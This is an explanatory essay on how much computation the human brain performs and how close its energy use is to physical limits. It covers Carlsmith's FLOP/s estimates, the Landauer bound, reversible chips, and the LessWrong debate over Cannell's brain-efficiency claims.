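David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London produced the most striking evidence that modeling a neuron takes a lot of compute. In 2020, they fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to match it closely. Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2×10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

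Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose channels open fully only when the membrane's voltage is already raised and then stay open for a relatively long time. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict its output.

The figure of 2×10^21 is probably too high, even if the method behind it is sound. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. If only the roughly 19 billion neurons in the cortex are as complex as the one in the study, the total falls to about 4×10^20. Skipping multiplications by zero could remove most of the operations in the first layer, where few inputs are active at any moment, but the other six layers account for more than a third of all operations.

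A larger saving would require a smaller network. Beniaguev and his colleagues said that one might exist, and released their data so that others could look for it. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do that network's work, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean a hurricane can do the supercomputer's work. The team proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

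The same question applies to dendrites more generally. A branch's response to a group of inputs can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now CEO of the AI company Anthropic, argued that this should add little to the compute needed, because dendrites form a tree and a neuron therefore can't have more branching points than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one function to the sum takes 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own function, raises the total to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

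Amodei assumes that the model processes every input at every time step, whereas the low estimate for synapses counts operations only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond, they could dominate that estimate. But 100 branches at about 10 FLOPs per update come to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, which is still within the Hodgkin–Huxley budget. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain would take 1,000 branches per neuron.

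Experiments from 2026 also suggest that dendrites don't multiply the computation required. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* describes versions of an image-recognition network whose units have 4, 16 or 64 artificial dendrites. All versions had the same number of connections and did the same amount of arithmetic. Those with dendrites were about as accurate as the original, provided that they kept at least a quarter as many neurons. The result held when the researchers removed 85% of the connections. The dendrites reduced how much data had to move between neurons but didn't make each connection more capable, which supports counting by synapse. However, each artificial dendrite only added its inputs and applied a simple function, so the experiments provide little evidence about the slow NMDA currents that made Beniaguev's neuron hard to predict.

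Precise timing could raise the estimate further. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, Carlsmith's baseline would be 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, and updating every synapse every 10 microseconds would take 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But these neurons help the owl locate sounds from tiny delays between its ears, which is an unusual task. In one large brain simulation, adding a single spike changed the whole network's firing pattern within half a second. Real brains constantly cope with random shifts in spike timing, so most thinking probably doesn't depend on the exact moment of each spike.

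Imitating the brain's physics digitally may also take a lot of hardware and energy. According to Sarpeshkar, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only 4 to 8 in an analog one, where currents represent the numbers directly. Hasler and Marr put the computing efficiency of biological systems eight to nine orders of magnitude above the level where they expect digital chips to stop improving. That comparison can't establish how many operations the brain needs, because any such efficiency figure already assumes a count of the brain's operations.

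### The case for lower numbers

We can test the mechanistic method on a machine we understand. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 ticks per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that matching it takes 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14, so the method would overestimate by a factor of 200,000. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain could be too high for the same reason, if single neurons and synapses are the wrong level for describing what the brain does.

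Some evidence suggests that many of the brain's neurons are redundant. One study found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about 10 independent dimensions. Many neurons may carry the same information because each is unreliable alone, and a digital computer wouldn't need the duplicates. But the animals in such experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and their brain activity might vary along more dimensions if they were doing something harder.

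Researchers have found the simpler description for a few small circuits. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to combine its inputs by taking logarithms and adding, which a computer could do directly. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm that moves its muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, warned Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth changes between modes, so a model that looks adequate may fail when tested on a wider range of behaviour.

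The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the same problem on a larger scale. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, so nobody had shown that the simple models were sufficient, even for a worm. The failure doesn't support a higher estimate, though, because lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

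Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. It had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, and it couldn't start again with a new design. The genome holds at most about a gigabyte, too little to specify each of the brain's 10^14 synapses separately. An engineer without these constraints might get the same results with less computation, but we can't infer how much less from the constraints alone.

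### How likely the range is to be right

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, which is partly why he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough. That figure is also about his median estimate for one specific type of brain model. His view that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s also draws on the limit method and on experts who thought the brain uses far too much energy per useful step to exceed that rate.

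Carlsmith says that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation suggested that the level of detail needed lies between spiking networks and the cell's metabolism. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating these would take 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s respectively. The workshop participants were also self-selected, and they were asking what it would take to reproduce a brain's workings, which may be much harder than matching its performance. The two groups' answers still differ by more than the choice of experts can easily explain, and no experiment has shown which is right.

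### What counts as an operation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "operation", which has no fixed meaning for a brain because nothing in the brain determines which level of detail a model should use. For the same event, a spike arriving at a synapse, one model performs a single addition, Sarpeshkar's model needs at least 40 FLOPs, and Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations in his upper estimate for simulating a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a whole brain range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules.

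The hardware affects the count too. On a digital computer, simulating a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes about 100 times as many operations as simulating an Izhikevich neuron. Hasler and Marr describe an analog circuit that imitates real ion channels with six transistors, the same number as a basic integrate-and-fire neuron. The digital computer needs the extra operations to solve the equations step by step, which the analog circuit avoids because its currents already behave much like the neuron's.

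If we counted only the operations that the brain's tasks require, the count would depend on the best known method for each task. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. The count would fall whenever someone found a better method, even though the brain hadn't changed.

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is still useful when we only need to know how much compute would be sufficient, as in premise 2. It can also help show whether a shortage of arithmetic is holding AI back. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4×10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of the range. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, Fugaku already had enough raw arithmetic to match a brain but lacked the software, training or fast enough memory.

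We can't infer the brain's efficiency from the range. A computer that needs 10^15 FLOP/s to match the brain would have to achieve 5×10^13 FLOP/J to do so on 20 watts. If its software needed only a tenth as many operations, a tenth of that efficiency would be enough.

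## What the Landauer bound allows on 20 watts

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, a machine that matches it on 20 watts can use 2×10^-14 joules per operation. That is nearly seven million times the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. How much of this margin a computer could use depends on how many bits it erases per operation, and in principle it could erase almost none.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

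A memory cell that stores one bit has two possible states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state. Ordinary arithmetic loses information in the same way. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), a computer adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer, 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall. If erasure halves the number for the memory cell, the number for its surroundings must at least double. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant (k, about 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so doubling that number adds k ln 2 to the entropy.

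In practice, the surroundings gain this entropy by taking in energy. The physicist Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a simple picture in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). Gas molecules with no energy all lie on the floor, and the more energy they have, the more arrangements are open to them. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy, so adding k ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at an absolute temperature T takes at least this much heat:

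minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, the Landauer bound is 2.97×10^-21 joules per bit erased, so 20 watts allows at most about 6.7×10^21 erasures per second. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg used 1.3×10^-21 joules and got a limit of 1.6×10^22. His limit is more than double the correct one because he used less than half the correct energy per bit.

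Cold surroundings don't lower the Landauer bound for a brain. The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the brain has to push its entropy out through the skull and blood, so their temperature sets the bound. A computer can run much colder, but it then needs refrigeration. At 4 kelvin the bound is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which exactly cancels the saving. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269 °C using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. The energy needed for cooling considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

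The formula kT ln 2 applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general version for surroundings at a single temperature as kT times the drop in entropy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, 2020). A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten holds 0.47 bits of entropy, so erasing it can release less than half as much heat. Some physicists dispute details of the principle, but most accept it. Carlsmith cites several experiments that support it, including one from 2012 that used a microscopic particle in a two-well trap.

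### From erasures to arithmetic

The limit on arithmetic depends on how many bits each operation erases, and Carlsmith considers several possibilities. If an operation erases a single bit, the limit is about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current digital multipliers also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient design in one comparison erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

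The table compares these ceilings with the bottom, middle and top of the range for the brain, and gives the gaps in orders of magnitude.

| Bits erased per operation | Ceiling on 20 W | Gap above 10^13 FLOP/s | Gap above 10^15 FLOP/s | Gap above 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7×10^21 FLOP/s | 8.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 (8-bit operation) | 10^21 FLOP/s | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 (present multiplier design) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 6 | 4 | 2 |

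The choice of brain estimate changes the gap by four orders of magnitude, and the number of bits erased per operation changes it by almost three. Halving the power from 20 watts to 10 would lower every ceiling by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The bottom row is an engineering limit for one kind of digital circuit, and other designs would raise or lower it. An analog circuit can multiply with a handful of transistors, so Carlsmith gives the 10^19 figure little weight. But multiplying 32-bit whole numbers with the same digital design would erase 8,192 bits, for a ceiling of about 8×10^17, less than ten times the top of the brain range. Real chips do worse still, because they erase roughly one bit whenever a transistor switches, and a digital multiplier contains thousands of transistors. These ceilings also leave out the energy to move data and to make each step reliable.

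Even the highest ceiling rules out some detailed brain emulations on 20 watts, at least on computers that erase bits as they go. Modeling the cells' metabolism, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10^25 FLOP/s, would exceed that ceiling more than a thousandfold. Sandberg considered a simpler emulation that runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at every synapse, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, for 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. By his figures, the limit allowed about 17 times as many operations as this would take. With the correct energy per bit, it allows about 7 times as many, so the emulation would not fit if each operation erased 8 bits.

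### Computing without erasing

Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who derived the bound in 1961, wondered whether a computer could avoid it by never deleting anything. He gave up on the idea because records of every step would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine describes how his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward while keeping its records, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the records to their blank state without erasing them.

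This is the basis of reversible computing. Every step must be logically reversible, meaning that its input can be worked out from its output. An adder, for example, can keep one of the two original numbers along with the sum. Bennett's first method took twice as long as an ordinary computation and needed a lot of memory. According to Riedel, Bennett's 1989 method makes large computations at most two or three times slower, with a modest increase in memory.

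Wolpert doubts that any of this gets around the bound. Reusing the computer requires returning it to its initial state, and he thinks erasing the stored records and the old input cancels the energy savings. Riedel is sceptical of such objections, because most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate steps than for inputs and outputs. Riedel's argument seems stronger, since running the computation backward already clears the records. The remaining erasure would take very little energy for a machine with human senses. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina takes in 36 gigabits per second, and erasing all of it at the Landauer bound would take about 10^-10 watts.

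Logically reversible steps can still waste energy, however, if the hardware gives off heat for other reasons. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed. Such a machine always gives off some heat, but it gives off less when it runs more slowly. With good enough hardware, the ceilings in the table would no longer apply, and a 20-watt machine would be limited by how slowly its owners were willing to run it, how many parts they could afford and how much energy it used to correct errors. That would strengthen premise 3, although the premise doesn't depend on reversible computing if 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

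### Can the bound cap what the brain needs?

Carlsmith's limit method applies the same bound to the brain. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than 7×10^21 bits per second, so perhaps no more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s is needed to match it. This argument is attractive because it might work even if neuroscientists have badly misunderstood how the brain computes.

Wolpert accepts the limit on erasures as a rough first estimate, but says a rigorous version would take a large research project. The brain constantly receives new inputs and performs many computations at once, while its total entropy hardly changes. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step, and nobody knows how to divide the brain's activity into steps. Counting only the 6.2 watts that reach the brain's cells as ATP would lower the limit to about 2×10^21 erasures per second.

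Getting from erasures to FLOP/s is harder, because a long computation can erase very little. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a great many operations, but in theory it needs no erasures, since multiplying the factors recovers the original number. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to cover this. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, you can use the mortar in an old bridge to work out how many bricks are enough to build another one, but only if the old bridge is made of brick. A steel bridge might contain hardly any mortar. To get a cap on FLOP/s, we have to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it.

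Riedel and Kaplan both expected the brain to erase bits frequently as it computes. Riedel noted that human-written software erases bits all the time, and that perception has to throw information away. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons carry its position and speed to your eyes, and your brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in most computing systems, because they rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Christiano objected that if evolution had access to useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start. Carlsmith doesn't find these algorithmic arguments decisive. The rock example suggests that the brain erases a lot of bits, but it doesn't show how many operations the brain performs per erasure.

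The arguments from hardware are stronger because they count heat instead of erased bits. If each useful operation in the brain releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, the cap holds even for operations that erase nothing. Measured biological processes generally release far more. One ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, so by Lennie's count a typical spike releases about 6×10^10 kT to send what may be one bit along an axon. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 molecules per second, so on his view less than 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match its useful computing.

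Kaplan also thought the brain was poorly suited to nearly heat-free computing because it is warm, its parts are large, and it wastes energy making its signals strong enough to stand out from the noise. Many of its signals also travel by diffusion, which always increases entropy. He thought the true figure was so far below the cap that he compared the method to using the world's population to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

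Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computers since the 1990s, was less sure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, he accepted the limit on erasures but said that some brain processes may be close to reversible. For instance, chemical reactions near equilibrium might do something useful for less than kT per operation. He knew of no evidence for or against this. He expected any such processes to have only a small effect on the computation needed, and he leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could leave them out.

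At least one biological process comes close to the bound. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, use only about 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Wolpert, who co-wrote the paper reporting this, expects neurons to be much less efficient but says he doesn't know.

The brain may erase far fewer bits than the cap allows. *Energetics of the brain and AI* cites a simple neuron model that loses about one bit per spike, which Sandberg scales to 10^11 bits per second for the whole brain. Erasing bits at that rate would take only 3×10^-10 watts at the Landauer bound. If this count were correct, a computer that matched the brain with 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would use 100 to a million FLOPs for each bit the brain erases, and the assumption of one erasure per operation would be badly wrong. The hardware arguments would still hold, because they don't depend on how many bits the brain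 erases.

Carlsmith concludes that the brain's abilities are very unlikely to require more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. He acknowledges that the arguments he finds most persuasive make little use of Landauer's principle. They rest on how much energy neurons and synapses waste, which makes kT ln 2 a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The cap is therefore good evidence against extreme estimates, but it is a judgment about biology rather than a physical limit.

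### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Riedel thought that reversible logic wasn't worth using in conventional computers, because they already lost thousands of kT per operation in other ways. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing reversible circuits, gives a reason to use it anyway. An ordinary chip stores a 1 as electric charge and erases it by dumping the charge, which turns all the stored energy, about a million times the Landauer bound, into heat. To recover that energy, a circuit has to drain the charge gradually, which requires a record of which wires hold a 1. Avoiding erasure can therefore save much more than kT ln 2.

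Adiabatic circuits save energy by raising and lowering their voltages gradually. Running a chip at half speed roughly halves the energy it uses per operation, so two such chips can do the original work for about half the energy. This suits AI, where many processors can share a computation, but the owner has to buy twice as many chips. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and steps to undo their work. The *RENESIS* tool converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and calculates whether the energy it recovers is worth the overhead.

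Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded and where Frank now works, tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings back and forth like a pendulum, so that energy from one operation can go into the next. Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the team put most of its effort into this power supply and kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers.

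A 30% saving is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude, while ordinary switching uses about six orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer bound. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and says that Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Peddie writes in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* that the company's early silicon is for proof of concept. Frank estimated in 2020 that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

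Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the bound. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that gives off 24 kT per junction, or about 35 times kT ln 2, not counting the energy used for cooling. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes doing ordinary logic by rotating the spins of single electrons instead of switching voltages. He calculates that a gate at 4 kelvin would use about 100 times kT ln 2 with the losses he assumes for an existing device, and that a better design could use less than kT ln 2. Nobody has yet shown a reversible computer that could run a large AI model on less power than an ordinary computer.

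### Comparing bits per joule

Efficiency figures near the Landauer bound can mislead if they leave out part of the energy, as when a figure for a cold memory bit omits the energy used by its refrigerator. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures of an intelligent system's energy efficiency, both in bits per joule. One counts the bits the system learns and retains about its environment. The other is based on how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. For a system that reuses its memory and returns to its starting condition after each round, they derive a learning limit of one bit per kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3.5×10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

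Takahashi and Hayashi also show how a system could appear to beat this limit. Suppose a machine receives a blank memory of n bits, and nobody counts the energy used to blank it. The machine can copy n bits into the memory with reversible steps and, if it works slowly enough, give off almost no heat, so its bits per joule can be as high as we like. The limit applies again once we count the energy used to blank the memory. They therefore ask researchers to state how the system resets, how long the task takes, and what their energy figure includes, such as cooling, sensors and idle power.

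Even with all of this stated, the result depends on the length of the test text. Their worked example compares two versions of the language model Pythia, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger one took an estimated 4.4×10^9 joules more to train and can compress a billion-token test text by an extra 4.5×10^8 bits, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. If the text were ten times as long, the gain would be about 1 bit per joule, even though the models had learned the same things and used the same training energy.

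## Whether the brain is already close to the limits

The Landauer bound allows far more operations on 20 watts than the brain needs by most estimates. Practical machines may still be unable to perform that many, because real switches and wires use much more energy than the bound. Estimates of how far the brain is from its limits range from a factor of 1.26 to 100 million, because they use different limits and different assumptions about how much useful work the brain does.

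### Yudkowsky's half-million-fold gap

The best-known claim that the brain is inefficient comes from an essay Yudkowsky published in late 2021. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the debate, he was arguing against the method of Cotra's report on when advanced AI would arrive. In the key passage, quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Yudkowsky points out that after each spike, neurons must move thousands of ions back across the membrane, all along their fibres, before they can fire again. He estimates that this makes the brain about 500,000 times less efficient at computing than thermodynamics allows.

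Yudkowsky compared neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. The enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but it has been under strong selection for more than 1.5 billion years because all of a cell's metabolism depends on it. The biological basis of general intelligence is far newer, so Yudkowsky expected the brain's methods of thinking to be less than 1% efficient as well.

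The energy that neurons use is consistent with a gap of this size. At three ions per ATP molecule, moving an ion takes about 8 kT, or 12 times the Landauer bound, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Pumping 10,000 ions therefore takes about 120,000 times the bound. By Lennie's figures, sending a spike through a synapse uses about 1.5×10^-14 joules, or five million times the bound. The brain is that far above the limit if each such transmission is equivalent to erasing one bit. If each is equivalent to erasing ten, the gap is a factor of half a million, as Yudkowsky said.

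### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell argues that a synapse does far more than switch one bit, and that any ordinary machine would need a lot of energy to do the same. His case, which he makes mainly in *Brain Efficiency*, starts with reliability. A device stores a bit by staying in one of two states, and random thermal motion can knock it from one to the other. An energy barrier between the states makes this less likely. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, E:

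error probability ≈ e^(−E/kT)

If the energy barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the device is wrong half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts (eV), it is wrong about 2% of the time, and at 1 eV, it is wrong less than once in 10^16 times. (One eV is 1.6×10^-19 joules, the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt.) An ordinary switch turns this energy into heat when it changes state. Cannell therefore takes about 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer bound, as the practical minimum for a fast and reliable bit.

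Wires add to this. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses 0.1 to 1 eV, so a signal needs about 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit for every millimetre it travels. Wires on real chips use close to this amount. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If they carry ten bits per second on average, together they need at least about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts at lower reliability or bit rates. Levy and Calvert estimate that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts, which is not far above the higher figure.

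Cannell treats the synapse as an analog device that multiplies the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The number of charged particles that flow represents the result. This number varies randomly by roughly its square root, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell raises this to about 100,000 to allow for errors by single particles at the brain's low voltage of about 70 millivolts. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses 1.6×10^-15 joules. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 of these multiplications per second, which would require at least roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

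Cannell says that about the same number of ions cross the receiving neuron's membrane in a typical synaptic transmission. If he is right, the ions that Yudkowsky considers wasteful give the signal its precision. The energy figures are also consistent with his claim, since Lennie's figure of 1.5×10^-14 joules for a spike through a synapse is only about nine times Cannell's minimum.

That result depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits. Each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of particles a multiplication needs. At 5 bits, which is closer to most estimates for real synapses, a multiplication needs only a sixty-fourth as many, and the gap grows from a factor of nine to about 600. Cannell replies that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and that the most precise synapses dominate the average because they use much more energy than the rest.

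The higher figures for wires and synapses add up to a minimum of about 2 watts, a tenth of what the brain uses, and the lower figures add up to 0.2 watts, a hundredth. Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. He also argues that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips should have overtaken it long before they stopped improving. Instead, manufacturers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while the brain is still ahead.

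### The energy of a reliable bit

The debate took place on the online forum LessWrong, where a contributor using the name DaemonicSigil (2023) replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil argued that Cannell had confused the energy needed to hold a bit with the energy needed to erase it. The reply accepted that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but only while the computer is using the bit. After that, a suitable machine can lower the barrier gradually, recover most of the energy and erase the bit, losing only about kT ln 2 as heat instead of the whole electronvolt.

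Cannell had supported his figure by citing a paper by Michael Frank, who researches reversible computing. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank's equation comes from a section that assumes the machine throws away all the energy in a bit, and that Frank goes on to explain how to recover part of it. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does throw that energy away, and that he had also cited Landauer and two other sources. He added that kT ln 2 applies only to a machine that takes unlimited time or makes errors half the time.

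DaemonicSigil agreed that present technology has to use about 1 eV, but thought a very advanced reversible computer could come close to kT ln 2. DaemonicSigil has the better argument on the physics, because the derivation of the Landauer bound doesn't assume a high error rate, although approaching the bound requires working slowly.

They also disagreed about multiplication. DaemonicSigil noted that a machine doesn't have to represent numbers by counting thousands of particles. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and discards them erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV at the Landauer bound. DaemonicSigil read Cannell's analog multiplication as needing about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much.

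No conventional circuit comes close to 0.32 eV. A digital 8-bit multiplier has roughly 3,000 transistors, so if each switched at 1 eV, it would use 3,000 eV, not counting the wires between them. Cannell says that digital multipliers start to beat analog ones at about 8 bits of precision, so switching to digital would save little in an ordinary machine. Cannell's figure is closer to what engineers can build than DaemonicSigil's, which shows what physics permits.

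### The energy of a wire

Cannell's argument about wires drew the most detailed criticism. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move it a given distance. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can be recovered when it slows down.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, objected to dividing a wire into tiles. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he says that a metal wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length fully determine how it carries a signal, so the wavelength of its electrons is irrelevant. Suppose a chip takes a tenth of a nanosecond to raise the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises almost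 equally along the whole wire. Neighbouring tiles never hold different bits, so the wire doesn't have to copy a bit from one tile to the next or erase an old value.

A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tiles to a 2012 paper by Cavin and colleagues, which Cannell had cited. That paper models the densest possible chip, in which each switch must pass its output to several nearby switches. As a simplification, it assigns the same energy to every tile. For long wires, it uses the same standard formula as Byrnes.

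Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested testing Cannell's limit by sending 40 gigabits per second over a long Ethernet cable, though he doubted this would beat the limit. A physicist who writes as spxtr then did the calculation for a rigid coaxial cable. The calculation appears in Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

The cable is 100 metres long and carries a 1-watt signal with a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz. By spxtr's figures, 94 milliwatts come out at the far end and 906 turn into heat. (The cable's rated loss implies 81 milliwatts at the far end, but this hardly changes the result.) The maximum data rate depends on how strong the received signal is compared with the thermal noise, which spxtr calculates at 100 °C, or 373 kelvin:

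noise = kT × bandwidth ≈ 2.6×10^-11 W

data rate = 5×10^9 × log2(1 + 0.094 ÷ (2.6×10^-11)) ≈ 1.6×10^11 bits per second

heat per bit = 0.906 ÷ (1.6×10^11) ≈ 5.7×10^-12 J over 100 metres

There are 100,000 millimetres in 100 metres, so the cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The low end of Cannell's range, 10 femtojoules, is more than 150 times higher. A weaker signal would lose even less energy per bit, because the heat falls in proportion to the power but the data rate falls much more slowly. With 1 milliwatt instead of 1 watt, the cable could carry about two-thirds as much data and would use less than a six-hundredth of the energy per bit.

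The calculation assumes a perfect sender and receiver and leaves out the energy they use. The cable is also far too thick to fit inside a chip or a brain. The calculation still disproves the idea that every metal wire must lose at least 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Byrnes has another explanation for why real chips use about as much energy as Cannell's model predicts. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts is enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips run their wires at the transistor's voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly 500,000 times the energy they need. For a typical wire, Byrnes's assumptions give about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which happens to fall within Cannell's range.

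Using the lower voltage would require a different kind of switch or a tiny voltage converter at each transistor. Byrnes describes several candidates, including a mechanical switch that carries hundreds of electron charges and so responds to a much smaller voltage. He thinks at least some of them face no fundamental obstacle, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. Optical links face a similar problem. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post cited an analysis showing a way to send a bit by light for 1 femtojoule in total. Cannell estimated that replacing all on-chip wires longer than 100 micrometres with optical links would affect about half the wiring and perhaps halve the energy used.

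Cannell later said he regretted calling his limit "fundamental". He restated it as a trade-off between energy, size and speed, in which larger or slower wires can use much less energy per bit. By his figures, thin axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and axons with an insulating sheath use about 5, which he considers similar to copper wires on chips. He thinks evolution and engineers would be unlikely to arrive at such similar values by chance. But if Byrnes is right, chips use this much because transistors need 500 millivolts, a constraint that axons don't share, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common limit.

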